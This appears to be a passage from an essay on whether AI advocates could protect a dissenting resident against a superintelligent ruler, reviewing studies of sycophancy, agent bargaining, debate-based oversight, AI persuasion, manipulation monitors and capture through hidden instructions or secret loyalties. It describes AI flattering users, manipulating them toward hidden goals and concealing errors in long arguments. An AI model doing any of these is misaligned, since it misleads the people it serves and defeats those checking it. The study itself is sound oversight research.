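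A strict delegate can also serve her badly, because it would press an objection based on a misreading of the map even if she would drop it as soon as somebody explained. A reasonable compromise is for the advocate to argue with her in private and follow her instructions in public. It can tell her that the new houses will be warmer and that the old ones flood. If she still refuses, it should argue for her refusal as well as it can. When it doesn't know what she wants and can't ask, it should tell the ruler so, because the ruler couldn't tell a confident guess from her real opinion.

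### Sharpening an objection until it changes

An advocate is supposed to improve the case of the person it represents, so some difference between what she first said and what it files is a sign that it is working. The danger is that it changes her beliefs or argues for something she doesn't believe.

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with people when agreement isn't warranted. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers have used the term for everything from accepting false claims to supporting a user's existing political views. An advocate is at particular risk of this because its job is to take the person's side.

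An advocate could mislead the person it represents without lying. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with an AI's help. The paper argues that a sycophantic AI shows people examples that fit their existing guess, so even true examples can make them more confident in a wrong answer. Among 105 people who used a GPT model with its default behaviour, confidence rose by 5.4 points on average between the first and third rounds, though the effect was small and varied a lot from person to person. People who instead saw random examples of the true rule came across numbers that contradicted their expectations.

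The farmer's advocate might similarly show her every study of a village that suffered after moving and none of a village that recovered. She would go into the hearing overconfident, and the ruler would have read the other studies.

Her views might also become more extreme. The title of a 2025 paper by Rathje and colleagues, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), states its finding: "Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence". The farmer started out willing to leave if the whole village moved together. After months with an advocate that praised her courage, she might reject that offer too. Her original objection was sound and the ruler could have met it, but the new one might be unsound and impossible to meet. She would then lose an outcome she once wanted.

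Flattery could also damage her relations with the other residents. If talking to her advocate made talking to people feel like hard work, as the title of the paper on human interaction suggests, she might stop going to village meetings. Her neighbours are the most likely to tell her she has gone too far, and she can't bargain as part of a group without them.

Tidying is harder to notice because it looks like help. The farmer says that nobody has the right to drown the valley, and her advocate turns this into a criticism of the rainfall forecasts, because that is easier to prove. The ruler corrects the forecasts and considers the matter closed. English planning officers have had a related problem with residents who let ChatGPT add concerns they hadn't raised to their letters.

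The advocate could also exaggerate how strongly she feels to try to get more for her. In the budget simulations by Anthis and colleagues, agents that stated their preferences in numbers gained less influence if they exaggerated. Being honest about how strongly she objects therefore doesn't necessarily put her at a disadvantage, though a different decision-maker might be easier to fool.

Asking the farmer whether she recognises the final version as her own is a useful but weak check, because people readily recognise themselves in a flattering description. It would be better to keep her first statement next to the final one, have the advocate explain each change, and ask her again a week later. A separate AI could also give her the opposing arguments before she signs. It might talk her out of a good objection, so she should be able to hear her advocate's reply.

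### Whether a machine's objection moves anyone

Even a faithful objection may be less effective when a machine voices it. Psychologists distinguish between authentic dissenters, who believe what they are saying, and devil's advocates, who argue against the group because somebody has asked them to. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that authentic dissenters were better at stimulating original thinking. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* that assigned devil's advocates often have no real disagreement to express and can't accurately represent views that people have kept to themselves.

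An AI could in principle combine the safety of a devil's advocate with the sincerity of a real objector. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee and Kim, 2025) describes a system designed to do this. A group member who disagrees with the majority sends the AI a private message, and the AI restates it as its own opinion so that nobody knows who objected.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of four. Three members of each group played senior employees and one played a junior. The groups chose whom to promote or which contractor to hire, and the instructions led the junior to prefer a riskier option than the seniors did. Juniors also believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, so they had a reason to keep quiet.

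Every group held one discussion without AI. In another discussion, half the groups had an AI that raised its own counterarguments. The other half had an AI that did this and also passed on the junior's private messages as its own opinions. Seniors knew they were reading an AI's messages but not that some came from the junior.

Passing on the messages backfired. Juniors rated their psychological safety (how safe they felt to disagree) at 3.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 without AI. They also felt less influential and more marginalised. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior who had expected the AI to give their opinion more weight felt intimidated when it didn't. Another complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal.

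Juniors rated their overall experience highest when the AI only raised its own counterarguments, at 4.92, compared with 3.79 without AI and 2.92 when it relayed their messages. An earlier experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), also found that an AI devil's advocate made some juniors feel less alone, though the rise in their psychological safety wasn't statistically significant. Across the discussions in the Korean study, however, groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time.

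Only twelve juniors used each version of the AI, and they were playing roles with assigned opinions. The seniors also thought the opinion they ignored was the machine's own, and they might have responded differently to an AI that openly spoke for a colleague, as the farmer's advocate would. The experiment is therefore strongest as evidence against advocates that hide whom they represent.

A superintelligent ruler probably wouldn't share the seniors' prejudice, since it is an AI itself. But it might still have a good reason to discount what an advocate says, because good writing would no longer show that anyone really holds the objection. This matters a great deal for the graves, where the ruler mainly needs to know that the farmer really minds, and less for an error in the rainfall figures, which is an error no matter who finds it.

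She could supply that fact herself by speaking to the ruler or attaching a recording of her first conversation with her advocate. The ruler could then check the advocate's version against her own words. But she would have to reveal who she was, which the juniors' private messages were meant to avoid. Some of her neighbours might be too frightened to do the same.

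## Whether a weaker advocate can stand up to a stronger ruler

Even an advocate that understands the farmer perfectly has to deal with a ruler that reasons better than it does. How much this matters depends on the situation. If they are bargaining, each needs the other's consent. If they are arguing before a court or a jury, the advocate has to convince somebody else. The ruler might also ignore the advocate and talk to the farmer until she gives up her objection. Researchers have tested AI systems in all these situations, though they could test only small differences in ability.

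### Bargaining with a stronger agent

The clearest test with real people and goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and nobody could step in once trading began.

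Anthropic ran four copies of this market. In two of them, every participant's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned how the markets differed only after filling in a survey about the results.

On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the advantage may have come from finding better trading partners rather than from haggling.

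The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be chance.

Losing without noticing is especially bad for dissent. In the deal that moved the whole village together, the cities kept a gain of $30 million, or $7,500 for each resident. A stronger advocate might have won the farmer half of that. With a weaker one she gets the $60,000 she said she would accept, so she is content and doesn't appeal, look for a better advocate or warn her neighbours. The ruler can then point to her as a satisfied resident. If she had lost in court, she would at least know she had lost. The fairness ratings participants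 gave their agents in the study by Anthis and colleagues could hide the same problem.

Anthropic discovered the loss by running the same market with a stronger agent. The valley's residents could compare their advocates with the best agent on sale, but that agent would still be much weaker than the ruler, so only the ruler could work out what an advocate as capable as itself would have won for them.

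An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in simulated sales of cars, electronics and houses. Compared with agents in an evenly matched pair, weaker sellers earned about 7% to 14% less and weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. This fits Kulveit's prediction that the cheaper model loses, though the losses were small.

Some weaker agents also made mistakes worse than haggling badly. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its buyer's budget in nearly 12% of cases. Other agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. The farmer's advocate could similarly reveal the lowest price she would accept.

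The strongest model doesn't always win, however. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Against the same seller, the buyer's share of the gain fell from 37.9% to 35.2% when the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2. But when models from different companies met, Alibaba's highly capable flagship got only 27% of the gain as a seller.

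Patience mattered far more than ability in these negotiations. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side would lose by waiting, and those losses explained 90% of the variation that the experiment was designed to produce in how the agents split the gain. A weak advocate might therefore do well against a brilliant opponent that is in a hurry. The ruler could be in a hurry if the cities were running out of water, but that would help the farmer only if the ruler needed her consent.

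Today's agents also fail to use advantages that a superintelligent ruler presumably would:

- Knowing more doesn't help them much. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, told one agent both sides' limits and left the other to guess. Game theory predicts that the informed agent will take most of the gain, but it consistently got the smaller share. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides, a buyer that didn't know the seller's limit still took 70%.
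- They can work out what the other side wants without profiting from it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that the opening offers largely determined the final agreement.
- They ignore leverage. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and agents conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak.

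These results probably make weak agents look safer than they would be against the ruler. They also suggest that an advocate built on today's models might waste a veto if the farmer had one. Training could help, but when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to make more profit, the agents bargained better and became less honest. A ruler that caught the farmer's advocate lying about the village might stop believing the advocate even when it told the truth.

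*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions one proposed protection for weaker agents, credentials that would let a person's agent deal only with others of similar ability. This might work in a market, where a buyer can find another seller, but a person who objects to the ruler still has to deal with that ruler. Matching agents by ability also wouldn't stop one side from having more of them, which *Agentic Inequality* (2025) counts as another source of unequal power.

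### Arguing in front of a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. They hoped that refuting a falsehood would be easier than defending one. A debater with a false claim has to support it with further false claims, and the other debater only has to expose one that the judge can check.

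Suppose the ruler tells a jury that compensation will cover everything the residents lose. The jury can't assess the whole calculation. But the farmer's advocate can show it the page that lists 4,000 separate relocations and includes no compensation for losing one's neighbours, and the ruler then has to explain that page.

If the hope is justified, being right partly makes up for being weaker. Some invented numbers show why "partly" matters. Chess uses Elo ratings, which convert a difference in strength into a chance of winning. Suppose that being right is worth 200 Elo points in front of a particular judge, and being wrong costs 200. The farmer's chances would then depend on the ruler's lead over her advocate as follows:

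| Ruler's lead in Elo points | Chance that a sound objection wins | Chance that an unsound objection wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 24% |
| 200 | 50% | 9% |
| 400 | 24% | 3% |
| 800 | 3% | 0.3% |

If the ruler has a lead of 400, sound objections would win about eight times as often as unsound ones, so a verdict for the farmer would be strong evidence that she was right. But about three-quarters of sound objections would still lose. A judge who knew how unequal the two sides were could compensate by finding for her whenever her advocate came close, but the judge might have no way to measure how strong the ruler was.

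Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when the judge could see everything, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Part of the benefit seems to come from the debaters quoting evidence to the judge. Debate should therefore help in the valley, where no juror could read all the rainfall records, as long as the advocate has access to them.

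Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked at when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model answered a coding or logic problem, the same model criticized the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five model pairings, the judge did better with debate than when it heard only a defence of the answer, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers.

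The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just noting the disagreement. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results are encouraging for a weak advocate. It may not have to keep up with the ruler through a long argument if it can find one error the judge can check.

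People also seem to benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but didn't improve when they questioned a single AI that argued for one answer. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

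Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in these debates, and a single model played both parts in each of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, so neither experiment shows what happens when the side that is right is also the weaker debater. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the strength of the debaters and the judge, and suggests that a judge specialised in oversight may remain effective against extremely persuasive agents. But according to Elasky and colleagues' summary of its results, every kind of oversight tested succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

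### Arguments too long to check

Theory offers some hope for an advocate with far less computing power than the ruler. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, and the dishonest side gains nothing from having vastly more. This would help the farmer a great deal, but the design runs into the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain an error nobody can find.

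Suppose the ruler divides its case for the dam into 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The advocate has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but it can't tell which step is wrong. If it picks one at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. To the judge, it looks like an advocate with a bad case, because it rejects the conclusion but can't find a flaw in the argument.

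Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to stop an AI from winning by hiding an error in a long argument. The prover, here the ruler, divides its claim into steps. The estimator, here the advocate, doesn't have to find the error, only say how likely each step is to be true. If the advocate thinks the ruler's conclusion has a 50% chance of being right and the argument has 1,000 independent steps, it could give each step about a 99.93% chance, because all of them would then be true about half the time. The prover must then say which estimates are wrong and in which direction, and the debate continues on a disputed step. If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, it can't reliably improve on the estimates, so it gains nothing by making the error hard to find.

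The guarantee assumes that the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, and that the honest side has computing ability comparable to its opponent's. The farmer's advocate doesn't have that ability. A ruler that knew where the error was could dispute only the estimates for sound steps, and might be right every time. Prover-estimator debate therefore helps most when the ruler has fooled itself, and less when it is deliberately hiding something that only it can find.

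### Who does the judging

Debate also assumes that the judge is neither of the debaters, but a ruler may judge complaints about its own decisions, in which case it doesn't need to win the argument. Even if the ruler is honest, the condition that Elasky and colleagues identified would usually not be met, because the ruler would be better than the advocate at recognising errors outside its own blind spots.

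A human jury or an independent AI could judge instead. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after a debate, and AI judges mostly didn't. When the researchers gave AI judges no particular beliefs to start from, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Both were still much more accurate than the human judges, who reached 57.6%, though the comparison is rough because the researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a false belief.

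Juries can do better than individual jurors. With a weighted vote, groups of people rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges produced a significant improvement. When similar judges deliberated together, those in the minority changed their minds more often when they were right than when they were wrong, but the pattern reversed on more varied panels. The valley's jury should therefore include people who think differently, and a panel of twelve copies of one AI might add little to a single copy.

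The ruler might also know its jurors well enough, after years of talking to them, to tailor its arguments to each one. Carro and colleagues didn't tell the debaters what the judges already believed, and they warn that advanced AI may learn to exploit judges' biases. An independent AI judge could read forty pages of demand forecasts and might be harder to sway, but someone would have to build one that isn't a copy of the ruler. It may be best to have an AI check the calculations and a jury decide whether the need for water justifies disturbing the graves.

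### Talking the farmer out of it

The ruler doesn't have to beat the farmer's advocate if it can persuade her to withdraw her objection. AI is already very good at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade strangers in text conversations. In one experiment, participants rated their support for a British policy out of 100, talked about it for around 14 minutes, and rated their support again.

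Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did. AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

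AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it spend a minute and a half on each, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

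The farmer's advocate could therefore ask for limits on the length and speed of the ruler's messages to her. The same limits might protect a jury, and the debates that Carro and colleagues used were already short, at 100 words a turn. But a superintelligent ruler might say a great deal in 50 words, and the experiment shows only that the limits held back current models.

Warning the farmer in advance might not help. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, and telling them that it would try to persuade them didn't measurably weaken its effect. The AI was mostly giving them good reasons to drop false beliefs, so the warning's failure wasn't a bad thing. But the result suggests that the farmer can't protect herself just by knowing what the ruler wants.

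An AI on her side might do more. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, with the help of an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time. For some participants, a second, weaker AI, called a warden, read the conversation and sent them private warnings. The warden couldn't block anything, but it reduced the manipulator's success rate to 30.4%.

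In simulations where other models played the people, manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the target, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. Most of the benefit came from having any warden, even a weak one. This is the best evidence so far that a weak advocate can protect its principal from a stronger AI.

The design of the warnings matters, though. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of a similar tool on 150 people. The only version that clearly worked warned people at the moment of manipulation without making them write a reply. It reduced how often they followed the AI's slanted recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Teaching people about the tricks beforehand didn't significantly help. Most participants never marked a message as manipulative, even when the warnings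 changed what they did, so the farmer might resist the ruler without being able to say what it had done wrong.

Wardens also raise false alarms. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the choice the AI properly recommended. In the investment task, Wachowiak and colleagues found that the warden sometimes treated sensible advice about returns as manipulation. A warden like that could lead the farmer to keep an objection she ought to drop.

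### If the gap is much wider

These results may not extend to a superintelligence. Weak wardens did almost as well as strong ones, but both were protecting people from tricks that a weak model could recognise. The ruler might use tricks that no advocate recognises, in which case the protection could disappear suddenly instead of declining a little with each step up in ability. The manipulators also couldn't read the warnings. A ruler would expect the farmer to have an advocate, and could spend months giving her reasons to distrust it before mentioning the dam.

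A wide gap in ability matters less when the rules limit how badly the weaker side can lose. A child who knows how to play noughts and crosses can draw with anyone, however clever. Bargaining can have a similar limit. The weakest models that Liang and Xu tested agreed to contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, but a simple program could have rejected all of them. If the farmer's advocate automatically refused anything below her minimum, the ruler might still take the whole $30 million gain for the cities, but it couldn't push her below that minimum as long as it needed her consent.

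A weaker advocate can still win an argument against the ruler when the ruler's mistake is easy to check. If the ruler has added up a column of numbers wrongly, the advocate can prove it to any judge who can add. But the ruler may never make such a simple mistake, and the errors that matter most could be ones that only another superintelligence would notice.

Persuasion may have no limit, because the ruler can change what the farmer is willing to accept. After enough conversations, she might tell her advocate that $20,000 would be plenty, and the program that protects her minimum would accept the new figure. The advocate could insist on waiting before acting on any such change. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Waiting several months might therefore undo much of a single conversation's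 effect, provided the ruler didn't keep talking to her in the meantime.

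## Who controls the advocate

If the ruler controlled the farmer's advocate, it would not need to defeat the advocate in argument or talk the farmer out of her objection. Such control is called capture, and a company could also capture an advocate. A captured advocate might still talk to the farmer every day, file her objection on time and sound as if it were on her side.

### Where someone could bend it

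Other people train, run, pay for and update the farmer's advocate, and write the laws it obeys. Each of them could weaken her objection, often without her noticing much.

| Point of control | How someone could use it | What the farmer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and objectives | Train the advocate on stories of successful relocations, or reward it for settling quickly | Probably nothing, because it would give her the same advice as her neighbours' advocates |
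| Hidden instructions | Add a line that it reads before every conversation, telling it not to mention the old mine | Nothing, unless she already knew about the mine or somebody leaked the line |
| Hosting and computing power | Read its private notes, give it less time to think, or switch it off before a hearing | The switch-off, but not the spying; weak arguments might just look like a weak case |
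| Funding | Pay the provider a fixed sum for each objection, however hard the case | Fast service, which she might like |
| Updates | Replace it with a milder model halfway through the dispute | A change of tone, if she remembers how it used to argue |
| The law it must obey | Forbid it to make certain arguments | A refusal, if it is allowed to explain itself |

An advocate could have a hidden loyalty, a tendency built in during training to serve somebody else while appearing to serve the user. This would be especially hard to detect. The advocate could win the farmer a tax refund and argue well about the access road, then argue less forcefully about the reservoir. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse"*, Greenblatt specifies that his AI representatives would have no "secret loyalties", but he doesn't explain how anyone would check.

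### Representatives and go-betweens

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make the fullest case against letting companies control advocates. They distinguish intermediaries who represent one side, such as lawyers, from those who go back and forth between the sides, such as matchmakers or Iago in *Othello*. Intermediaries also differ in whose interests they advance and in how much they shape what the two sides can do together.

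Amazon, Google and Meta are intermediaries that act in their own interest and have a lot of influence. They take a share of the transactions they arrange, often in data or attention, and they may stop people from dealing with each other directly. eBay, for example, looks for and blocks users who try to exchange contact details.

A platform agent is an AI agent that deals with users but serves the company that runs it. Kapoor and colleagues expect such agents to give companies much more power than websites do. Targeted advertising relies on statistics about billions of people and usually has little effect on any one of them. An agent that had handled someone's messages and shopping for years would know her "like a close friend" and could influence her individually. It could also choose what news she saw, favour products whose makers paid the company, and prevent her from even trying to break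 the company's rules.

They think platform agents will be the default, for several reasons:

- Platform companies already have the users, and records of how those users work help them train better agents.
- They have spent billions on AI and want a return.
- They can buy smaller rivals or undercut them.
- The companies most likely to displace them, such as OpenAI and xAI, want to become platforms themselves.

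Customers may not resist, because an agent from a familiar company is convenient. Many of the valley's residents might use whatever agent came with their phones.

An agent advocate, as Kapoor and colleagues use the term, would act only for its user. It would run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, so that she could see what it did and what data it collected. Two people with agent advocates could deal with each other without submitting to the arbitrary power of a company between them.

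### What independence requires

Such an advocate first needs a capable model that no platform owns. A small company could build an advocate on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but Kapoor and colleagues consider that too fragile because either supplier could change its strategy. They prefer open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In 2025 the leading ones came from companies such as Meta, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The American companies could use their licences to forbid agents that take revenue from their platforms, and the Chinese models had to follow the Communist Party's rules. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democracies to fund public models. They also want affordable public computing power, because they doubt that people's own devices will be able to run good advocates soon.

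Regulators would have to stop platforms from blocking advocates and make sure users can take their data to another provider. Agents would need credentials that identify who is responsible for them, and shared protocols so that agents from different makers could communicate. Clearinghouses, modelled on the systems behind online payments, would check transactions for fraud and collusion. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do only one job.

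Kapoor and colleagues respond to three reasons platform agents might not cause much trouble: agents may stay unreliable, websites may block them, or customers may like them. They reply that promoting advocates would be justified even if only some of the harms they predict occur. Agents lie on a spectrum, and Kapoor and colleagues want to move as far towards the user's end as is safe.

Others doubt that anyone can build a true advocate. Nobody knows how to guarantee an AI's loyalty, a company that sells advocates has the same profit motive as a platform, and most earlier attempts to decentralise the internet failed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these obstacles are serious and want governments to intervene for that reason, but they think the odds are better this time. Someone who leaves a messaging service normally loses touch with everybody on it, but an advocate could run one group chat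 across several services, so a small company could start a rival service without persuading everyone to move.

The remaining objection is that advocates do nothing about criminals who use AI, agents that collude, or lost jobs. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but say that advocates are meant to deal with platforms. They argue that, with proper safeguards, advocates would improve on the default without making anyone worse off.

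Their answer about loyalty is the weakest. It explains how an honest company could attract customers, but not how the farmer could tell an honest company from a dishonest one. Their remedies also assume that the government is separate from the platforms and willing to restrain them. A superintelligent ruler would be both the largest platform and the regulator, and a "public" model would belong to the ruler.

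### Law, provider, user

Krier accepts that an agent can't be loyal to its user alone, and compares its loyalties to a set of Russian dolls. The outermost doll is the law, so an agent must refuse to help with fraud or hire a hitman. The next is the provider, which can set its own rules and might avoid subjects that would damage its brand. The innermost is the user. The agent should be her "tireless, personal advocate", adjusted to her values and holding a private profile of her that she controls.

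This is roughly how human lawyers work. The farmer's lawyer can't forge a deed for her, and a law firm can turn down her case. She can accept these limits because her opponent didn't write them. Even when she sues the government, she can ask a court to strike down a law that stops her from being heard.

However, the ruler would write the law, a danger the commenter under Greenblatt's post warned about. Advocates that put the law first would therefore be putting the ruler first. If the ruler decreed that no advocate may obstruct a project essential to the water supply, every layer would still work as Krier intended, but nobody would argue against the reservoir.

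Removing the outer layer would be a mistake, because an advocate that obeyed only its user might help an angrier resident poison the cities' water. A better solution is a short, fixed list of prohibitions that covers violence and fraud but doesn't restrict argument or access to the courts. People could train advocates to follow this list and ignore later additions, which would help as long as the ruler couldn't retrain them.

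Krier proposes dealing with a sovereign that breaks its promises by making its conduct more visible. If agents publicly record what everyone's rights are worth, theft becomes more embarrassing, and automated audits could detect corruption. But neither would do much to restrain a ruler whom voters can't remove.

### Whether customers would leave a disloyal agent

Krier relies mainly on competition to discipline providers. He writes that when switching is very easy, "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned". He points out that many companies now develop or adapt models, that prices are falling, and that users don't need their friends to use the same agent.

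Kapoor and colleagues expect switching to be much harder, because an agent that has spent years learning about its user will serve her better than a new one. The farmer could move her records, but her new advocate might still take months to learn which complaints she really means, and a dispute over a reservoir might be decided before then.

Switching also helps only if she notices the disloyalty, and there is some evidence that she wouldn't. In *Project Deal*, people whose weaker agents got them worse prices didn't seem to notice. Those agents weren't disloyal, but disloyalty would show up in the same way, as a worse result than she could have had. A disloyal agent might also try to hide what it had done.

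Advocates would then compete on what customers can see, such as speed, price and friendliness. An advocate that gently talked people out of difficult objections might get excellent reviews. Krier himself says the hardest part is designing an agent that is mostly aligned with its user and showing that it is.

A consumer group could give the same dispute to every advocate on sale and publish the results. This would expose an advocate that was much worse than its rivals, as long as the providers were independent of one another. If the ruler licensed every provider, their advocates might all be equally timid.

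### Lawyers whom judges choose

American courts offer a human parallel. Defendants who can't afford a lawyer have a right to one at public expense, and in many places judges choose private lawyers for them.

*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compares public defenders with court-appointed private lawyers in Philadelphia murder cases. From April 1993, one in five defendants who couldn't pay for a lawyer went to a nonprofit public defender with salaried lawyers, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. Assignment depended on the order in which defendants arrived, so the two groups should have been alike. The study covers 3,157 people charged between 1994 and 2005. Because some defendants later changed lawyers, Anderson and Heaton used the original assignment to estimate the effect of having a public defender.

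Public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, their chance of a life sentence by 62%, and their expected time in prison by 24%.

To find out why, Anderson and Heaton interviewed twenty judges and lawyers. Judges had reasons to prefer undemanding lawyers, because defence costs came out of the court's budget and long trials delayed other cases. Lawyers who wanted more appointments had a reason to be undemanding. Appointed lawyers also needed a judge's permission to hire an expert, while the public defender had its own fund. One appointed lawyer denied that any of this affected how he or his colleagues worked.

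The pay was also very low. A lawyer earned a flat $2,000 for preparing a murder case for trial, however long it took. Anderson and Heaton calculate that two appointed lawyers who worked the hours typical of a federal death penalty trial would have made just over $2 an hour. A separate study, *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense*, isolates the effect of flat fees. Lawyers on flat fees reported 11% fewer hours on poor clients' cases and finished them 25% sooner. They were also 36% more likely to finish a case on the day they first met the client.

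An AI advocate wouldn't resent working for nothing, but its provider would save computing power on every case that ended early.

The Philadelphia results don't separate the effect of the judges' influence from the effects of low pay and of lawyers working alone. The appointing judge was also chosen separately from the trial judge, so the parallel with a ruler that picks its own opponent is loose. But public money paid for both kinds of lawyer, which is mildly encouraging for the farmer. It suggests that an advocate can take the state's money and still serve its client, provided the state can't choose the advocate, limit its spending case by case or drop it for being a nuisance.

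The public defenders' clients were also 76% more likely to plead guilty to at least some charges. Anderson and Heaton think the public defenders spent more time with their clients, won their trust, and persuaded them to accept lesser charges. One appointed lawyer thought time with the client was "highly overrated" and generally took a client's wish for a trial at face value. The farmer therefore can't tell from how hard her advocate fights whether it has been captured, because a loyal advocate might urge her to settle and a captured one might take her case to a hearing and lose it.

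In *Pay to Play?*, Sukhatme and Jenkins (2021) looked more directly at how judges choose lawyers. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, judges run for election and accept donations from lawyers who appear before them. Sukhatme and Jenkins compared these donations with the appointments in 290,633 felony cases between 2005 and 2018. On average, judges gave their donors more than twice as many cases as other lawyers, although Texas law called for assigning cases in rotation. The average donor earned $31,081 in fees from the judge they had supported, and Sukhatme and Jenkins estimate that donors earned back more than 27 times what they gave.

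One lawyer gave a judge's campaigns $9,000 and received at least 1,974 cases from him. The lawyer had missed the same filing deadline for two clients on death row, and judges kept appointing him after both men died.

The donors' clients did no better than other defendants and, if anything, were less likely to have their charges reduced or dismissed, win an acquittal or avoid prison. Sukhatme and Jenkins suggest that donors took on too many cases to give each one enough time. Lawyers were not assigned at random, so donors may have differed from other lawyers in ways the data don't show, though the two groups had similar education and experience.

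A ruler could influence the valley's advocates without donations if it decided which company supplied them. Companies would soon learn what kind of advocate won contracts, and the ruler might never have to ask anyone to argue less forcefully against the reservoir.

### Duties of loyalty

All these lawyers already had a professional duty to put their clients first and avoid conflicts of interest. Kapoor and colleagues cite proposals to give AI agents a similar duty, called a fiduciary duty, and suggest credentials to certify that an agent has accepted it. An AI has no money to pay damages, so in practice the duty would have to fall on its provider. A useful version would require the provider to reveal who pays it, refuse secret instructions from anyone else, and warn the farmer before an update changed how her advocate argued. She could sue if the provider broke these rules.

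American lawyers also have rules that protect their independence in advance. One bars outsiders from investing in law firms, since investors might influence how lawyers treat their clients. A similar rule for advocates would exclude most large AI companies.

Suing over bad representation is difficult even with independent courts. An American defendant has to show that the lawyer's work was unreasonably poor and that there is a reasonable likelihood it harmed the defence. Anderson and Heaton think this test tolerates an "enormous and troubling chasm" between good lawyers and bad ones. If her advocate failed to mention the old mine, the farmer would likewise have to show that it might have changed the ruler's mind, and only the ruler would know.

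Anderson and Heaton also quote the lawyer Stephen Bright, who complained to Congress that the same judge appoints a defence lawyer and later decides whether that lawyer was good enough. The ruler would do both in every case.

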